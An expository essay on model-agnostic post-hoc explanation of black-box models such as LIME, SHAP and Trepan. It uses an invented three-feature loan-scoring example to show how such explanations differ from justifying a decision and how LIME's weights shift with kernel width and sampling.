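# Explaining black-box decisions from the outside: model-agnostic post-hoc methods

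## Black-box models and explanation from the outside

Model-agnostic post-hoc methods explain a computer model's output without examining how the model computes it. Someone changes the model's inputs, records how the outputs change, and uses those records to explain the decision. People want these explanations in lending, medicine, criminal justice and other fields where models now affect people's lives. Often neither the person affected nor the official who acts on the result can follow the computation. Researchers have developed many ways to produce such explanations, but it is much less clear whether an explanation of this kind can justify a decision by giving reasons why it is right or permissible.

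### Models, scores and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an answer. The description consists of features, which are recorded facts about the case, such as an applicant's income or whether she has missed a payment. A learning algorithm builds the function from past cases with known outcomes. A lender, for example, would use old loans, some repaid and some not.

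Many models return a score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision, such as refusing any applicant whose score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.45, applicants who score 0.46 and 0.95 are both refused, and a change that lowers the second applicant's score to 0.50 still leaves her refused. Explaining her score is therefore a different task from explaining her refusal, and it is easy to mistake one explanation for the other.

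*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes black-box models that are proprietary from those that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Its main example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Deep neural networks are the usual example of models that are too complicated. The owner of one can read every number in it and still be unable to say why it returned 0.80 for one person and 0.30 for another.

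Publishing a model ends its secrecy but does not make it any simpler. A published model can still be too complex for anyone to understand, while a secret one may be only one line long. When a company says that it cannot explain its model, it therefore matters whether it means that the model is secret or that it is too complex.

Whether a model is a black box depends on who is looking at it. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as credit scoring and loan qualification, counts technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, alongside secrecy and the scale of machine learning. An equation that a statistician understands easily may mean nothing to a loan applicant. For explanation from the outside, what matters is whether the model is opaque to the person who has to explain it. A formula written by a lender's own analyst can still be a black box to the lender's complaints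 office.

### Query access

Someone who cannot use a model's internal workings may still have query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, and nothing more. With query access, they can remove a missed payment from the input and see what score the model itself produces.

People outside the developer often have only query access to a model. Lenders, for example, buy credit scores from bureaus that do not disclose their methods. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across three US bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. They conclude that the three systems either have very different and undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. A bank that buys one of these scores cannot tell which. The secrecy also has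 a commercial motive, since, as Rudin points out, a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if an interpretable model replaced its own.

Users commonly access large language models through an interface that takes in text and returns text, while the parameters (the numbers set by training) stay on the developer's servers. Some developers publish the parameters, but there can be many billions of them, so the model is still hard to understand for anyone who downloads it.

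Investigators also differ in how much access they have to a model. Guidotti and colleagues raise two questions on which they found too little literature to survey: whether the investigator can query the model at will or has only a fixed file of past decisions, and whether she knows all the features the model uses. A refused applicant has the least access, with one input and one output. A journalist with ten thousand past decisions has far more, but if the file contains no low-income applicant with a clean payment record, she cannot create one to test. The best-known methods assume free querying and a known list of features, which few people have besides the lender's own staff or an auditor whom the lender has let in.

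Even an investigator who can query a model freely usually cannot test every possible input, since thirty yes/no features produce more than a billion combinations. The investigator therefore works from a sample. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists sampling variability among the drawbacks. A different sample may produce a different explanation, even for the same model and applicant.

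### Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local, global

An explanation is post-hoc when a separate procedure produces it after the developers have built the model. A person can instead read some models directly, such as a short decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions ending in an answer. A method is model-agnostic when it needs only query access, and so works on any kind of model. Many post-hoc methods are not model-agnostic, because they use the internals of a particular kind of model, such as a neural network.

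*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for keeping the explanation separate from the model, even when developers can look inside it. Developers can then pick whichever model predicts best, replace it later, and keep giving explanations in the format users have learned. Rival models become easier to compare because the same procedure explains them all. The explanation can also use terms that people understand, even if the model doesn't use them. For example, a text classifier may represent words as long strings of numbers, while the explanation lists the words themselves.

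Where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, using a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) identifies a limitation that seems unavoidable for model-agnostic post-hoc methods, which is that nobody can guarantee that the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Agreement between an explanation and what the model does is called faithfulness, and an outsider has to test for it because she cannot see inside the model.

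Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, which is what someone refused a loan wants. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, and would suit a regulator who suspects that a lender treats young borrowers unfairly. Local explanations of the same model may disagree, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, because a flexible model may use a feature in different ways depending on the other features. For example, a missed payment can count heavily against one applicant and not at all against another, and the two explanations may both be correct.

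### From rule extraction to general-purpose tools

The approach grew out of work on neural networks in the 1990s. Networks often predicted better than decision trees, but people could not interpret them, so researchers tried to extract readable rules from them after training. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these efforts in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential.

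Many of the techniques worked only on networks with a particular design or a particular kind of training. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network supplies the answers. Two years later, their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by generating cases and having the network label them. On four data sets, covering congressional votes, heart disease and two problems in DNA analysis, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test cases. Trepan needed the network only to answer queries, so it could be used on other kinds of model too. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, described it as applicable to a trained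 network "or any other learned model", which is the idea now called model-agnostic explanation.

A Trepan tree is a global explanation because it imitates the network over the whole range of cases. Ribeiro and colleagues object that global imitations are often either unreadable or too simple to represent the original. Their tool LIME, presented in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model around a single decision and works on any classifier. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides a score among the features with a formula from game theory. They also showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one mathematical form. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) call SHAP and LIME standard tools in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity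 in Explainable AI*, which is about how much the two methods' outputs can vary when someone adds a little noise to the input.

### A loan refusal

An invented case, small enough to check by hand, gives the methods something to work on. A lender's model uses three features, each of them 0 or 1. L is 1 if the applicant's income is low. M is 1 if she missed a payment in the past year. T is 1 if she has spent under a year in her job. From these the model computes a risk score, meant as an estimate of the chance that she will fail to repay:

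Risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10T + 0.40LM

LM is L multiplied by M, so the last term counts only when both are 1. The lender refuses applicants who score 0.45 or more. An applicant with a low income, a missed payment and a new job scores 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.80, so the lender refuses her. Whoever has to explain the refusal cannot see this formula and can only query the model.

| Low income (L) | Missed payment (M) | Under a year in job (T) | Risk | Decision |
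|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Refuse |

In the rows that differ only in the missed payment, a missed payment does not change the score of applicants whose income is not low. For applicants with a low income, it adds 0.40, which is enough to turn an approval into a refusal. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Interactions will be hard for the methods to report, because a common format for an explanation is a list of features with one number each, which has no entry for the joint effect of two features.

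Measuring this applicant's features one at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing only her low income lowers her score by 0.60, to 0.20. Removing only the missed payment lowers it by 0.40, to 0.40, and removing only her short time in the job lowers it by 0.10, to 0.70. These falls add up to 1.10, although she scored only 0.80. The sum counts the interaction's 0.40 twice, once under income and once under the missed payment. Any method that gives each feature a single share has to split that 0.40, and the formula does not determine how.

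Ribeiro and colleagues describe a neural network that rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive solely because of the combination of "not" and "bad." Their explanation, a list of words with weights, gave both words a positive weight. Someone who read the list without the sentence might well conclude that the network treated "bad" as praise.

Time in the job raises a different problem because it affects the score but never the decision. A short time in the job adds 0.10 to any applicant's score, but the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment. "Your short time in the job counted against you" would be true of the score. But if the applicant reapplied after longer in the job, with everything else unchanged, she would score 0.70 and the lender would refuse her again.

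With only eight possible cases, a person with query access could run them all and record the results in a table. Nobody could do that with the 130-odd factors of COMPAS, so a fair test of the methods has to assume the full table is unavailable here too. Even the full table would not show how the model works, because a stored list of eight numbers would produce the same outputs as the formula.

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that her low income and missed payment together led to the refusal, and that without the missed payment she would have scored 0.40 and got the loan. Eight queries would confirm both statements. But they don't show that the refusal was right, because they don't show whether low-income borrowers with a missed payment really do default that often, or whether 0.45 is a defensible cutoff.

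## Interpretability, explanation and justification

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused may want to know how the model computes its scores, which facts in her record led to the refusal, or what entitled the lender to refuse her. These questions correspond roughly to interpretability, explanation and justification. Researchers disagree about what the three terms mean, which makes it easy to present an account of what caused a decision as if it showed that the decision was right.

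### Competing definitions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that machine-learning papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided interpretability into transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. In the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A weaker sense, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton also counts understanding the training algorithm as a form of transparency, for example being able to prove that it will always settle on a single solution. Post-hoc interpretability covers what else people can learn from a model, such as a sentence about a decision or a list of similar past cases, and often leaves the model's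 workings obscure. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter's *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction between how a model functions and how and why it behaved as it did.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) takes its definitions of interpretability and justification from Biran and Cotton, who surveyed the field in 2017. They define interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how it was actually made. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Biran and Cotton also call research on post-hoc explanations "prediction interpretation and justification". Much of that research, however, reports which inputs mattered without assessing whether the decision was good.

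Miller equates interpretability with explainability. He counts a decision as interpretable whether an observer understands it because someone explains it or because the system makes decisions that are easy to understand. Rudin sees a "chasm" between explaining a black box and using an interpretable model, and argues for replacing black boxes where the stakes are high. The dispute is only partly about terminology. On Miller's usage, a good enough explanation makes a black box interpretable, while Rudin denies that an explanation added afterwards can substitute for a model that people can read.

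The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's academy of sciences, distinguishes several terms. "Interpretable" implies some sense of how the technology works, and "explainable" implies that a wider range of users can understand why or how it reached a conclusion. "Justifiable" implies an understanding of the case in support of an outcome, and "contestable" implies that users have the information they need to argue against it. The briefing notes that people use these terms inconsistently. For example, the Royal Society uses "transparent" to mean some access to the data or algorithm, whereas Lipton uses it to mean understanding the mechanism. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also includes the justifiability of a system's design, use and outcomes. A ministry that promises a transparent system may therefore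 mean that it will publish the code or that it will show the system's decisions are justified.

Zhou and Joachims (2023) use "justification" in a sense close to the opposite of Biran and Cotton's. In the setting they studied, people who use a model's predictions of reoffending to make decisions must also explain those decisions, which gives them a motive to defend whatever they decided. Zhou and Joachims call the resulting account a "justification" to distinguish it from a good-faith description of the system.

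### The usage adopted here

From here on, interpretability means how well a person can understand the way a model's workings produce its outputs. Explainability means how well someone can give an understandable account of the outputs, whether or not the account describes those workings. These definitions are close to the Royal Society's usage but differ from Miller's. Using separate terms makes it easier to say that model-agnostic methods can make a model more explainable without making it more interpretable.

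A justification gives reasons why a decision is right or permissible, rather than what caused it. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar distinction to Hénin and Le Métayer, for whom explanations describe the system and justifications appeal to a standard outside it, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues treat justification as an attempt to win the recipient's reasoned agreement, and do not think it always needs an outside standard. Their case study is Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Its designers say it complies with the law, but this does not answer rejected applicants, who mostly complain that good students deserve the places they want.

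This observation is useful for understanding why justifications fail to persuade, but agreement is a poor test of whether a decision is right. Tajouri and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, in which a company automatically rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people could reasonably accept that reason, but the company may still be using addresses to exclude poorer or ethnic-minority candidates. If so, the discrimination would be just as wrong even if every rejected candidate accepted the reason.

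Knowing the purpose of a decision isn't enough to show that it is justified, either. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes two senses of "why": "how come?", a request for a process, and "what for?", a request for a reason. Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because designers wanted them to be. A lender could answer the first question by citing the applicant's low income and missed payment, and the second by citing its aim of avoiding bad loans. The applicant could still ask whether that aim makes it acceptable to refuse her on those grounds.

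### Hard cases

The loan formula is highly interpretable because anyone who can multiply can follow it, but it is a black box to the applicant because she can't see it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts black boxes with interpretable models, which provide the reasoning for each prediction, but a secret one-line formula is both. It is simpler to treat being interpretable and being a black box as separate properties. Interpretability concerns what a person could understand if she were shown the workings, whether or not she has access to them.

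Even a decision tree, which has a reputation for being readable, can be too large to understand as a whole. Suppose every applicant answers eleven yes/no questions in a lender's tree, and each answer leads to a different next question. The tree then has 2,048 possible endings and 4,095 nodes. Anyone can trace one applicant's path in a minute, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind or say how it treats young borrowers in general. An applicant who reads her own path still can't tell whether someone much like her took a different branch and got the loan. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction, and argues that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

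Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a neural network's output, can be post-hoc without being model-agnostic. Lipton describes a version that calculates how sharply the output would change with each pixel, which normally requires access to the network's internals. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes another, in which researchers cover one part of the image after another and record how the output changes. Both are post-hoc, but only the second works with query access alone. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) divides post-hoc methods into model-specific and model-agnostic ones. Lipton concedes that his own division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability is not absolute, because some analyses done after training try to establish what a model's parameters do,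 which he counts as transparency.

An accurate explanation can count against a decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity, and an auditor discovers this by changing only her recorded ethnicity and seeing the refusal become an approval. The auditor's report explains the refusal and is also strong evidence that it was unjustified. Conversely, a reason that might justify a decision can fail to explain it. Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions supposedly based on "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

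If a judge decides by instinct and then writes sound legal reasons, her opinion does not explain her decision, but it may well justify it. An appeal court can check the reasons against the law and the evidence without knowing anything about her psychology. Legal theorists therefore distinguish how a judge reaches a decision from how she defends it in public. Lipton similarly suggests that people in general may decide by one process and explain by another.

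It matters what a lender's model bases its refusals on, even if the lender can find good reasons for each one. The judge's opinion supports only one ruling. If her instinct responds to a defendant's accent, it will do so again in cases where no good reasons are available, and her conduct is wrong even when the outcome happens to be right. A lender's model handles thousands of applicants by the same procedure, so a bad basis for refusal will affect many people whose cases nobody reviews.

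### AI rationalization

Some researchers openly aim to produce plausible reasons rather than true ones. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define AI rationalization as explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. The explanation need not reflect how the system decided. They argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons and make up a plausible account when pressed, and that listeners still accept such accounts as some insight into the speaker's mind.

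The researchers tested the idea on Frogger, an arcade game where the player must get past cars and across floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of an action and a spoken reason. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that generates typical remarks for each situation, then trained a neural translation network to turn game situations into remarks. On three maps, the network's remarks matched the right rule of the grammar in 78%, 69% and 80% of test cases, compared with 17%, 20% and 18% for always giving the most common kind of remark. In a second study, people compared robots that played identically and found the rationalizing robot more satisfying than one that only announced its moves and one that only gave numerical values.

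The accuracy figures measure agreement with a grammar of what human players say. The translation network received the move and the situations before and after it, but no information about how the game-playing program chose the move. It would therefore have produced the same remark for a program that made the same move in the same situation at random.

A lender could build a similar system by training it on letters that loan officers used to write. For the applicant with a low income, a missed payment and a new job, it might write that her employment history is too short. Loan officers give reasons like this, the fact is true of her, and she would probably find the reason sensible. But time in the job never changes the lending model's decision, so waiting another year would not help her.

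Ehsan and colleagues instead imagine someone working beside a robot who needs quick, intelligible comments on what it is doing, and they accept that more accurate explanations may have to supplement these. Miller suggests that if the goal is to build trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, when it leads the person to act in some positive way. He adds that the explainer and the recipient then have different goals. This difference seems decisive for a refused borrower, because she wants to find out whether the refusal was a mistake, while the lender may simply want her to stop asking.

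### From explanation to justification

It is easy to slide from "this is why the model refused her" to "so the refusal was justified." Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. These factors moved the decision.
2. The facts about this person are correct.
3. The factors are legitimate and relevant grounds for the decision.
4. The model gave them acceptable weight.

If all four hold, the decision is justified. A post-hoc method can at best support (1) and part of (4).

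Query access is most useful for establishing which features a decision depended on. Queries to the loan model show that the refusal depended on the applicant's low income and missed payment, not on her time in the job. This is conclusive with three features, but with more than a hundred, an outsider's support for (1) depends on how faithful the explanation is, which must be tested separately.

No such method can check whether the facts are correct, because the model scores whatever record it receives. If the missed payment was a bank's clerical error, the applicant should have scored 0.40 and got the loan, but an explanation citing the missed payment would still describe the model's behaviour accurately. The explanation does help her indirectly, because she now knows to check the missed payment rather than her employment dates.

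Whether a feature is relevant to a decision depends partly on evidence, but a real pattern can still be a poor basis for the decision. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A faithful explanation would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But a hospital that used the predictions to set priorities would have given these patients less of the treatment that was protecting them.

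Showing that a lending decision is legitimate requires an argument about what lenders may do. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a lender who says that an applicant's income is below the threshold for safely covering the instalments. The applicant can still question the threshold. The lender then appeals to a credit policy meant to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot afford, and to the statistics and regulatory guidelines behind it. Nobody could find out whether the lender is right about these things by changing the model's inputs.

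Judging whether a model gives a factor acceptable weight requires knowing how that factor affects its decisions, which queries can help establish. In the invented case, they show that a missed payment counts only against applicants with a low income, so two people with the same missed payment can be treated differently because of their incomes. Queries cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Missed payments may predict default only among people with little money to spare, or the lender may have had too few records of better-off borrowers who missed a payment for the algorithm to learn from. The query results would be the same in both cases. Queries also cannot locate the cutoff, since no possible applicant scores between 0.40 and 0.70. A lender with a cutoff of 0.65 would make the same eight decisions as one with a cutoff of 0.45.

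Any assessment of weight must also include facts to which the model gives none. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant who defaulted because of a short-term health problem and has since repaid all her debts on time. The invented loan model has no feature for illness or later repayment, so no experiment on its three inputs can reveal either fact.

A lender could skip (1) and, like the judge in her opinion, give reasons that would support the refusal regardless of what caused it. But then the explanation contributes nothing to the justification, which the lender has to establish entirely by other means.

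Setting out the premises also gives the applicant something specific to dispute. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need more than "mechanistic" information, such as how a model processes its inputs, to decide whether and how to contest a decision. Lipton suggests that a useful explanation of a contestable decision must make claims that can be shown to be false and offer a way to change the decision if they are. For example, the applicant could disprove the claim "You missed a payment in the past year", but "You did not meet our lending criteria" gives her nothing to check.

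### Functional understanding

The philosopher Páez asks what kind of understanding these methods provide. On the traditional view, scientific explanations have to be true, and he thinks true causal explanations of an opaque model's decisions are impossible. He therefore proposes that the field aim instead for understanding, which can rest on useful simplifications. A subway map gets distances and tunnel positions wrong, but passengers can use it because it gets the lines and stations right. A simple proxy model that imitates a black box can be useful in the same way, if people know where the imitation is inaccurate.

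He is much less enthusiastic about methods that only track how decisions vary with inputs. He borrows a distinction from psychology between mechanistic and functional explanations. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed (mechanistic) and because its owner set it to wake her (functional). He thinks model-agnostic methods provide functional understanding, which is "different and more limited" than understanding how the parts of a model depend on one another.

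Páez argues that answering "what if" questions about a model requires knowing how it works. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth cannot say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, but someone who understands the climate can make a reasonable estimate. Similarly, a person who tinkers with a model's inputs can form only weakly supported generalizations. He also worries about dataset shift, when the cases a model is used on come to differ from its training data. A purely functional account may not reveal whether the model has picked up a pattern that will last. He thinks such an account also makes it harder to assign responsibility when a decision causes harm.

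Páez's point about counterfactuals seems too strong. If an outsider submits the applicant's record without the missed payment and the model returns 0.40, she has observed what this model does with that record rather than extrapolated from a trend. The point is easier to defend for records that nobody has tried, and for what will happen after the lender retrains the model.

His distinction between functional methods and proxy models is also unclear. He presents LIME as a functional method, yet it fits a linear model around a single case, and he lists linear approximations among the most widely used proxy models. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan produces a decision tree, the other common kind of proxy, and it only needs to query the black box. At least some model-agnostic methods therefore produce the kind of account he recommends, and the question is whether their proxies imitate the black box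 well enough.

The position of Zerilli, also a philosopher, amounts to a more direct objection. He argues that an explanation with an intentional structure that tracks the system's behaviour will often be enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified. Roughly, such an explanation describes the system as if it acted on beliefs and goals, as in "It treats a missed payment as a warning sign when income is low". This leaves out the arithmetic, but it gives a regulator what she needs to ask whether a lender may treat people that way. Learning that the formula multiplies L by M, or that a neural network spreads the same rule over a million parameters, would not help her answer.

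Zerilli allows that some cases call for deeper explanations. He seems to be right about whether a ground is legitimate, since that depends on how the lender treats people and hardly at all on how the model is built. Páez's worry still applies to the requirement that the explanation match the model's behaviour. An outsider can confirm that the explanation fits the records she has submitted, but for a model with many features these are a tiny fraction of the possible records, and she can't inspect the model's workings to see where the explanation might fail.

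## Local surrogate models and rules: LIME and anchors

An explanation of a whole model has to hold for every input the model might receive, which is hard to achieve in an explanation short enough to read. LIME and anchors, two methods by the same three researchers, describe only how the model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. LIME does this with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, and anchors do it with an if-then rule. Both methods need a definition of "similar", and the explanation can change a good deal depending on which definition is used.

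### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first describes the case in simplified features, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when switched off. For a text, a simplified feature is usually a word. For a photograph, it is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, which is switched off by painting it grey. The model being explained may use quite different features.

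LIME then makes perturbed copies of the case by switching off random selections of features. It converts each copy back into a form the model accepts and records the model's output. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, then fits a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a random forest (1,000 decision trees that vote), which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

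Formally, the explanation ξ(x) of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ Loss(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, G is a family of readable models, and g is one candidate from that family. The kernel πₓ gives each copy its weight. Loss measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means the candidate with the lowest total, so LIME trades accurate imitation against readability. For linear explanations, the loss and the kernel are

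Loss(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the perturbed copies, each written as z in the form the model accepts and as z′ in 0s and 1s. D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the copy, and the kernel width σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. With σ = 3, the weights are 0.89 and 0.64, so the farther copy counts for about 70% as much as the closer one.

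The penalty is zero for an explanation with up to K features and infinite for a longer one. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression technique that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. K reflects how much a reader can take in, regardless of how many features the model uses. With K = 1, the refused loan applicant would learn only about her low income.

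Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies of the case that LIME generates, and showing the user the result.

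### Wolves, huskies and snow

To show what LIME could reveal, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose twenty training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

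The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including two errors, one on a wolf without snow and one on a husky with snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

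The second result is impressive, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because nobody in the experiment saw explanations of a good classifier, and highlighted patches might have made people suspicious of that one too.

The same researchers also found a flaw that nobody had planted. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. In both cases the explanation was good evidence against the model, because snow and email headers are plainly the wrong grounds. A list of sensible-looking words would have been much weaker evidence for the model,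 since a classifier can use the right words but weight them badly.

### One refusal, several sets of weights

The loan model has only three yes/no features, so LIME can query every possible copy of the applicant's record and there is no sampling error. Switching a feature off sets it to 0, and D² is the number of features switched off. The slopes still depend on the kernel width:

| Kernel width σ | Low income | Missed payment | Under a year in job | Surrogate's score for her | Surrogate's score without the missed payment |
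|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases equal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, each slope is the average score of the four cases that have the feature minus the average of the four that lack it. For low income, that is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. As the kernel narrows, the weights of four records become negligible compared with those of her own record and the three that differ from it in one feature. Each slope then approaches the drop in her score when that feature alone is removed. The difference between the equal-weight and narrow-kernel slopes comes entirely from the interaction between income and missed payments. Time in the job doesn't interact with either feature, so its slope is the same at every kernel width.

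The last column matters most to the applicant. Without the missed payment, the model would approve her, but the equally weighted surrogate gives her 0.50, which is above the cutoff. Someone who relied on it would wrongly tell her that a clean payment record would have made no difference. The surrogate with σ = 1 would lead to the same mistake.

I don't think any one width is the correct one, 

but a wide kernel and a narrow one do answer different questions. A narrow kernel gives the effect of changing one fact about this applicant, and a wide one gives the average effect across all kinds of applicants. She cannot tell from a bare list of weights which of these she has received.

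The weights also depend on whether LIME explains the score or the decision. If f is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, equal weighting gives slopes of 0.50 for low income, 0.50 for the missed payment and 0 for time in the job. These slopes better explain why the lender refused her.

### Theory and measurements of instability

If LIME fails on models that people can already explain by hand, there is little reason to rely on it for neural networks. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what a slightly simplified LIME returns for a linear model. With enough samples, its coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features the model does not use get zero. However, the constants of proportionality can differ between features. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel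 width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature dropped out of the explanation. The surrogate's prediction for the case being explained was also generally wrong, regardless of the number of samples.

For tabular data, LIME's standard software also sorts each numerical feature into bins, by default four of equal size. The simplified feature records whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, showed that two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary can get very different ones. In one experiment with a linear model, switching from four bins to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. This can happen because LIME in effect compares the example's bin with the average of the others. For an applicant with a middling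 income, the middle bin of five has about the same average as the other four, so income seems not to matter even if the model relies on it heavily.

They also found that changing the width can turn a coefficient from negative to positive, and they advise a wide kernel to avoid this. The software's default is often so wide that all samples get almost equal weight. For the loan applicant, the default they give would produce slopes of 0.42, 0.22 and 0.10, close to the first row of the table. A wide kernel therefore makes LIME stable but less local, and here it leads to the wrong conclusion about the missed payment.

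Results for text and images are fairly reassuring for simple models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and small decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found the same for linear models and simple shape detectors. It also showed that, for smooth image models, LIME's coefficient for each patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over that patch. Integrated gradients is a method that needs access to the network's internals.

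Random sampling is a separate source of instability. Suppose someone queries only four of the eight loan records: the applicant's own (0.80), one with all three features off (0.10), one with only a missed payment (0.10) and one with only a low income (0.30). A linear model fits these four scores perfectly with slopes of 0.20 for low income, 0 for the missed payment and 0.50 for time in the job. The explanation would give the most weight to time in the job, the one feature that never affects the decision. With three features it is easy to query all eight records, but with a hundred features even 5,000 queries cover only a tiny fraction of the possible records.

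*GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable version of LIME, calculates how many samples are enough to bring LIME's coefficients close to their long-run values. The number grows at least sixteenfold with each additional feature, and halving the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by more than 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but it shows why narrow kernels need more samples.

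Ralinirina and colleagues tested the stability of explanations for models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They added a little noise to each of 30 test cases, ten times, and scored how stable the explanations were, with 1 meaning no change. LIME scored 0.70 on a random forest, 0.66 on XGBoost (another model built from decision trees) and 0.74 on a neural network. SHAP scored 0.90, 0.98 and 0.69 on the same three models.

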